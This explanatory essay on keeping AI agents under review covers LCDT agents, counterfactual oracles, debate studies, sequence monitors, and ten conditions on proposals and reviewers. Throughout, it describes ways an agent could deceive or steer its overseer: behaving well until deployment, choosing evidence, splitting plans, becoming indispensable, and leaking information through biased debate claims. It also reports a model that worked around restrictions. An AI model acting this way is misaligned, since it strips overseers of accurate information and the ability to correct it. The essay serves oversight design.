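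Hubinger and Shimi mainly want such an agent to reveal bad aims early. In one of their test problems, an agent doesn't know whether it is in training, where misbehaving earns 1 point and ends the run, or in use, where misbehaving earns 4. A deceptive agent would behave well until it was in use. An LCDT agent assumes its behaviour can't affect what an overseer does, so it has no reason to wait. It misbehaves at once, and the developers can see that something is wrong.

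LCDT greatly limits what an agent can do. An LCDT agent can't usefully ask a person to open a door, because it assumes that asking makes no difference. If its only reward were the manager's approval, every list would look equally good to it. Hubinger and Shimi therefore propose using it to imitate a well-advised person, which doesn't require influencing anyone. The method also depends on the agent's model labelling people as agents. If the model represented the manager as a mass of small parts, none of them labelled as an agent, the agent could still deceive her.

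One reader of the post objected by asking what an LCDT agent would expect if it burned someone's kite. The agent would have to conclude both that the kite was gone and that its owner was as likely as before to be flying it. Hubinger accepts this because the agent holds the false belief only while choosing an action, and the belief doesn't interfere with what the agent learns.

A more serious objection is that the agent would accept any amount of harm for a tiny gain, provided the harm came through other people's decisions. A purchasing agent might leave a safety warning off a delivery note to save a minute, assuming the workers were just as likely to wear gloves without it. Hubinger replies that the agent would do the same in training, where developers could correct it. That helps only if the situation comes up in training and somebody connects a worker's injury to the missing warning.

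LCDT doesn't fully stop an agent from exploiting later approvals either. As one reader pointed out, an agent that can't change which button someone presses can still change what the buttons do. If the purchasing agent expected the manager to tick "same as last week", it could change what that box ordered, although it would see no reason to hide the change. An agent can also still follow a plan that it carries out in several parts. Hubinger and Shimi give the example of an agent that starts building a factory because it expects its later self to continue, even though it can't set out to change that later decision.

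### Answers scored only when nobody reads them

Another way to make influence worthless is to score only the output that nobody sees. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies this to an *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions. A mechanism occasionally, at random, hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and an automatic system scores that answer against the real outcome once it is known. The rest of the time, the oracle shuts down with a score of zero before anyone reads its answer.

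If F is the true outcome and o is the oracle's answer, the score for a hidden answer can be −(F − o)². The oracle then does best by answering with the average value F takes when nobody reads the answer. It gains nothing from an answer that would change F by persuading people.

In one experiment, a small neural network forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to the sum of 70% of what it would otherwise have been and 60% of the forecast. For a company that would otherwise make 6, a published forecast of 6 produced a profit of 7.8. An oracle scored on published forecasts would do best to forecast 10.5, because publishing that number produces a profit of 10.5 (4.2 + 6.3). The counterfactual oracle, which was scored only on hidden forecasts, learned to forecast 6. Its error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, while its published forecasts stayed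 wrong, as the design intends.

This works for a question such as how many valves a factory will use next week, because someone can hide the answer and still count the valves. It doesn't work for a purchasing list, because if nobody reads the list, nobody places the orders, and there is no result to score. The company could have a machine place the orders from hidden lists, but then the only lists scored would be ones that took effect without review. Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment even when the answer is hidden.

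The manager must also do without some forecasts, about one a year if one weekly forecast in fifty is hidden. If she asked a second oracle to replace a hidden forecast, the first would be predicting a world in which she had read the second one's answer. Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids the loss of forecasts by hiding them only inside the oracle's planning model.

Oracles can also split a harmful message into pieces. Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design limits each answer to a short list of safe options. If the list has 32 answers, two oracles can still produce 1,024 combinations, some of which may be dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore advise settling the first oracle's reward before asking the second.

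Scoring an oracle on hidden answers doesn't guarantee that it will learn to optimize only for hidden answers. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that the design adds safety only to the extent that it makes the model ignore the consequences of its answers, which depends partly on how the model represents the hidden case. The same doubt applies to decoupled approval and path-specific objectives, because training can leave an agent with aims that nobody rewarded.

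### Influence without a motive

Even an agent with no motive to influence its reviewer will often influence her. In the apple experiment, the agent trained on true rewards had nothing to gain from the blocks, yet it disturbed them in 6% of episodes.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt found a larger effect in the simulated news recommender that Krueger and colleagues built, where readers grow more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in readers' tastes but didn't stop it, and they didn't noticeably reduce accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed people the same topics more often.

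Removing the motive is enough only if what the designer wants to protect is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare something stable to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They think political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand influence from many directions. The beliefs of a busy manager who learns about her suppliers mainly from one agent's reports are probably less stable. An agent indifferent to what she believes might keep its reports short to save effort and leave out a price rise, and it would have no reason to correct her afterwards.

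An agent with a path-specific objective might still take advantage of influence it has had by accident. In one simulation, an agent wanted to reach an ice cream before it melted, but a person was blocking the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushed him in. With a path-specific objective that held his position fixed, the agent took the long way round. But when the researchers made one in ten of its moves random, the agent sometimes pushed him in by accident and then deliberately took the short path. Similarly, a purchasing agent that had accidentally given the manager too high an opinion of one supplier could treat that opinion as a fact about the world and propose the larger order she would now accept.

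## What proposals and reviewers would have to be like

An agent can influence its reviewer by accident even when it has nothing to gain from doing so, and training may give it aims that nobody rewarded. Conditions on proposals and reviewers could protect the purchasing manager in both cases, because they don't depend on what the agent wants. The ten conditions below come from analyzing the three routes rather than from empirical findings, and nobody has tested them together.

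### Four conditions on proposals

The manager could require each proposal to be worth carrying out even if the project stopped there, much as environmental regulators asked whether a project had independent utility. This would stop pieces of a plan that are useless on their own. It would still allow the small orders, and it would allow the list that leaves out a renewal because the omission saves a fee.

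She could also make the agent declare what a step is for and what it expects to propose next. The declaration may be false, but she can compare later proposals with it. Its most useful part would be a list of the options that will disappear before the next review, because the list should include the lapsing contract and she can check the dates herself. But an agent that may plan only a week ahead can't honestly describe its next three months, and one that favours a supplier out of habit has no plan to declare.

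She would also have to be able to undo the step at a known cost. An order with a £500 cancellation fee meets this condition, but selling the only machine that makes a fitting probably doesn't. The figure should come from the contract or a buyer's quote, because an agent could understate it to get approval.

Finally, a reviewer who refuses a proposal should still have a workable option that the agent did not create. In January the manager might agree a standing order with two suppliers, which goes out automatically whenever she refuses a list. The factories then keep running on Wednesday, and the agent's list has to be better than the standing order, not just better than an empty warehouse. If the fallback were last week's list, the agent could make the fallback slightly worse every week.

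### Six conditions on the reviewer

Reviewers need some evidence that doesn't come from the agent. In the persuasion model, half of the approved proposals were unsafe because the agent chose the test. A manager who phones one randomly chosen supplier each week has a source that the agent didn't select.

Fixing the criteria beforehand stops the agent from proposing a standard that suits its evidence. It also keeps the reviewer from judging mostly on price one week and on reliability the next. But an agent can learn a fixed limit and stay just under it, which makes it easier to split a plan across several proposals unless the reviewer also looks at past approvals together. She can catch accumulated harm by keeping a running total of the right quantity, and she can catch some harmful combinations by checking the company's present state.

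She should compare the result with the original baseline as well as with last week. This helps even the three managers who went from four suppliers to one through a series of votes. Suppose they held a final vote between the outcome and the original four suppliers, and could restore the four for free. Having four suppliers would beat having one by 3–0 and having two by 2–1. Having three would beat having four, so the agent could reduce the number to three but no lower. However, an old baseline becomes outdated, and comparing against it also counts changes that other people made for good reasons.

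A second reviewer who wasn't involved in the earlier approvals has no past decision to defend and no long, pleasant history of working with the agent. But he is much less useful if he reads only the agent's summary, because he then has the same blind spots as the first reviewer.

The last condition, which Schulman proposed, is that the reviewer show she understands a step's reasons, benefits and drawbacks. He thought this could be hard for the AI system to achieve, because it might have to teach her the background and even quiz her. A quiz should expose approval out of habit. But the judge in the persuasion model understood everything, including how the other side had chosen its evidence, and still approved the unsafe cases. And if the agent writes both the lesson and the quiz, it decides what she learns. A colleague could instead write one question for her to answer each time, such as "What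 will you be unable to do next Monday if you approve this?"

| Condition | Shaping the evidence | Making later approval likely | Splitting the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth doing if the project stops there | No help | Little help | Stops pieces that are useless alone |
| Purpose and next steps declared | Gives her a claim to check | Shows which options will expire | Shows departures from the declared plan |
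| Can be undone at a known cost | Limits the damage once she notices | Keeps earlier choices open | Works if she adds up the costs |
| Refusal leaves a workable option | No help | Removes the emergency | No help |
| Some evidence from elsewhere | Main protection | Little help | Helps her keep accurate totals |
| Criteria fixed beforehand | Stops the agent choosing the standard | Keeps her standards steady | Can make it easier |
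| Past approvals considered together | Little help | Shows how her options have narrowed | Main protection |
| Comparison with the original baseline | No help | Shows what she has lost | Catches accumulated harm |
| Second reviewer with no stake | Helps if he has his own evidence | Counters misplaced trust | Helps if he sees the history |
| Reviewer shows she understands | Little help | Counters habit | Helps if the questions cover past steps |

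No single condition blocks all three routes. The smallest set that addresses each route seems to be independent evidence, a fallback that the agent can't worsen, and cumulative review against the original baseline. Being able to undo steps supports all three conditions and also allows a simple guarantee.

### What restoring the starting state guarantees

Let V₀ be the value to the manager of the company as it stood before the agent's first step, and Vₙ its value after the last step, counting everything gained or lost on the way. Assume that after every step, including the last, she can restore the starting state at a total cost of at most c. That total has to include losses she can't recover, such as a week of missed production. Assume also that she knows the true value of her options. After the last step she can keep what she has, worth Vₙ, or restore, which leaves her with at least V₀ −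 c. She takes the better option, so she ends with at least

max(Vₙ, V₀ − c) ≥ V₀ − c.

She therefore never ends more than c below where she began. If the company started at 100, c is 5, and a year of bad steps brought it down to 70, a restoration at the end of the year would bring it back to at least 95.

The proof uses only her final choice. She could have approved every earlier list without reading it, as long as the total cost of restoring stayed within c. Restoration has to be possible after every step because any step may be the last.

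Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, proved a related result for an agent that a person can ask to shut down. The agent leaves the person no worse off, on average, than some neutral level if three conditions hold. The person must be *vigilant*, asking for shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse. The agent must be *obedient*, shutting down when asked. It must also be *cautious*, which means that shutting it down would leave the person no worse off, on average, than the neutral level. Vigilance and obedience ensure that the agent continues only when that is at least as good for the person as shutdown, and caution ensures that shutdown is at least as good, on average, as neutral.

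Caution is required because an agent could otherwise make itself indispensable. If shutting it down would do enough damage, even a vigilant person would let it continue. The purchasing agent would become indispensable once only it could reach the suppliers. The limit c serves a similar purpose in the restoration result.

Both results only protect the person from loss. Carey and Everitt point out that an agent could meet all three requirements while curing cancer and manipulating someone into giving it more computing power, because the benefit outweighs the manipulation. The purchasing agent could likewise keep most of the gains for its own purpose. In the agenda-setter example, a manager who wanted a 50% share and started from 30% would accept up to 70%. If restoring the old share were as bad for her as another 5 points of deviation from 50%, she would accept up to 75%.

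### What happens when an assumption fails

If the manager doesn't know the true value of her options, the agent can again manipulate her through evidence. Suppose her estimate of each option can be wrong by up to e. She may then keep an arrangement that is 2e worse than restoring, so her greatest loss rises from c to c + 2e. If c is 5 and e is 10, her greatest loss rises from 5 to 25.

Restoring when she should have kept the new arrangement never leaves her more than c below the start, but keeping it when she should have restored can. She can limit the loss to c in both cases by keeping the new arrangement only when it looks at least 2e better than restoring, which is 20 points here, but she would then undo many real improvements. She also has to know how large e is, and an agent that controls her evidence can make her errors larger than she thinks.

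Suppose instead that she can restore the starting state after every step but the last. She then has to predict how the last step will turn out before approving it, because she can't undo it afterward. An agent splitting a plan could save the irreversible piece for the end, for example by proposing to sell the idle machine after the other two changes are in place. If an early step is the irreversible one, she judges every later proposal against a worse alternative. The lapsed contract makes approval more likely for this reason, and she could have corrected that first mistake if she had been able to restore the starting state.

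The limit on total cost matters most when steps are small. If undoing each week's orders costs £200, each week looks safe on its own. But after 52 weeks, restoring the starting state costs £10,400, and a manager who knows all the true values will rationally keep an arrangement £10,000 worse than the one she started with. So she has to keep a running total of the cost of going back and refuse any step that would take it above c. The total must also include what she has already spent on restorations, because a manager who restores the starting state ten times and lets the agent try again each time may pay up to 10c.

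Restoring also has to work when she asks for it. Carey and Everitt note that switching an agent off may be dangerous if it runs an electricity network, and may achieve little if it has passed its work to other agents. Stopping the purchasing agent doesn't cancel orders it has already placed.

The proof also assumes that the manager's preferences don't change. If a year of slanted reports has convinced her that one supplier is ideal, she can still restore all four contracts, but she won't want to. Perhaps the best use of a second reviewer is to have someone who hasn't read those reports make the final comparison for her.

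### Whether AI assistants can help the reviewer

The proof holds only if the reviewer can value her options, which gets harder as agents become more capable. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as the gap between a system and its overseer widens, so they plan to use AI to help oversee very powerful systems. The evidence suggests that whether this helps depends a good deal on what the AI assistant shows the reviewer and whose interests it serves.

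In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked paid online raters to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker got 87.7% of 1,918 sentences right, compared with 75.1% for the average rater. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was lowest, it got only 60.5% right, while the majority vote of several raters got 71.3%. Using the majority vote for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

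They then tried nine kinds of assistance on the difficult sentences. Only one clearly improved accuracy, from 69.3% without help to 73.3%. It showed raters the fact-checker's search results and quotations from web pages, without its reasoning or verdict. Raters who saw both the verdict and the reasoning did better than unassisted raters when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. When raters had the quotations and several of them voted on each difficult sentence, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy.

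In a later round, after the pool of raters had gained practice, quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the version with reasoning, verdict and confidence now made raters less accurate. This fact-checker also had no incentive to mislead anyone. An assistant seeking approval could choose genuine quotations that all supported the same conclusion, so the result supports giving the manager evidence rather than verdicts only if the agent doesn't choose the evidence.

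A manager deciding whether to accept one agent's proposal starts in a weak position. Researchers call this arrangement *consultancy* and compare it with *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which many human judges reached wrong answers because a single adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

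*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with a single adviser on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. Among participants who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, the share who chose the correct claim rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. Debate clearly helped, but 57.6% is not far above guessing.

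When Carro and colleagues combined people's separate judgments by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. In another experiment, letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy. Two managers reviewing the same proposal should therefore probably write down their decisions before they talk.

Replacing the managers with AI reviewers gave less consistent results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though this may have been due to chance. In panels of identical models, lone dissenters abandoned a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. Panels of seven judges drawn at random from five models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion. Newer, more capable models might judge better, but the agents they would review have improved too.

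That is important because the gap in ability may matter more than the reviewer's own ability. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study of four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap. Every method did worse as the overseen system grew stronger. AI critics help people find flaws in summaries and code but sometimes invent problems, according to the same paper. A false objection wastes the manager's time and may make her ignore the next one.

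Even a debate that always reached the right verdict would leave the agent some room to manipulate its reviewers. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) model a debater that makes a series of claims while an opponent looks for errors. The checks tolerate small errors, so the debater can bias each claim slightly in one direction and still win. These biases convey information about a question the debater wasn't asked, and the total amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Comparing claims across rounds limits this but requires more checking. The model measures how much information gets through and does not measure whether the listener changes her mind. Still, it suggests that small biases can accumulate within a review, just as small orders do between reviews.

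AI assistants therefore need to be reviewed too. The manager could plant lists with known faults among the real ones and count how many the assistant misses. She could measure her own misses the same way. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* bases its guarantees on two such rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If each rate is 10%, a false claim gets past one check at most about 20% of the time, and past three independent checks less than 1% of the time. But checks that all start from the agent's own delivery records are not independent, and planted faults may be easier to find than faults an agent is trying to hide.

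### Monitoring a sequence of actions

Cumulative review now has at least one large practical example. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work on its own for long periods. The model sometimes worked around restrictions in ways that existing tests had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access to it. The company concluded that each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve.

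OpenAI added a monitor that examines the sequence of actions so far, instead of one action at a time, for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs and made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

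When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be low severity and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored limited access. OpenAI was assessing its own system, and the post gives no detection rate. Still, the post is direct evidence that a developer found reviewing single actions insufficient and that reviewing sequences helped.

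This monitor might notice an agent repeatedly trying to get round a refusal. It would be less suited to detecting a year of small orders, each placed for a defensible reason, because they break no instruction and cross no boundary. For that, the manager would also have to tell the monitor how much dependence on one supplier is too much. If the agent started a new session every Monday, the monitor would need the records of all earlier sessions.

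### What the conditions cost

Monitoring uses computing power and slows work down. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Staff are expected to pause suspicious activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Separately, stricter security for research systems caused significant costs and delays. OpenAI deliberately made its first sequence monitor conservative and has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Pressure to weaken a safeguard usually begins with such efforts.

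Testing the reviewer's understanding also takes time. A 15-minute quiz each Monday to show that the manager understands the list takes up little of her week. With hourly reviews, the same quiz would take ten hours of a 40-hour week, before she had checked any evidence. A second reviewer adds to the work and may take two days to reply, during which a supplier's offer could expire. It would be sensible to keep the quiz and the second opinion for steps that are hard to undo and for a random sample of the others.

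Requiring every step to be worthwhile alone also rules out good plans that bring no benefit until they are complete. Testing a new supplier might cost £2,000 a week for four weeks and then save £30,000 a year. None of the first three weeks is worth paying for if the test stops before the fourth. The manager could set aside £8,000 that she is willing to lose on the plan and count it towards c. An agent could waste that money, but it couldn't use the unfinished plan as a reason to ask for more. She would need one allowance for all such plans, because otherwise the agent could start a new plan every month.

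Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about what stepwise approval can still achieve. He imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically within a year but doesn't know how. An AI system that cares only about reward for its next proposal could get her to that goal if she can recognise good next steps. If it can persuade her to approve bad ones, she gets plans that look good but fail, which he distinguishes from plans designed to seize power. His argument assumes that the system has no longer-term aim, and he accepts that developers may not be able to control a system's aims well enough to ensure this.

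Some effects can't be undone. An agent may reveal the company's costs to a supplier, or a missing safety warning may lead to an injury. The restoration result offers no protection for such steps, because c has no useful limit. The manager has to decide based on a forecast, so these are the proposals for which she most needs evidence the agent didn't select and a second reviewer who hasn't heard the agent's case.
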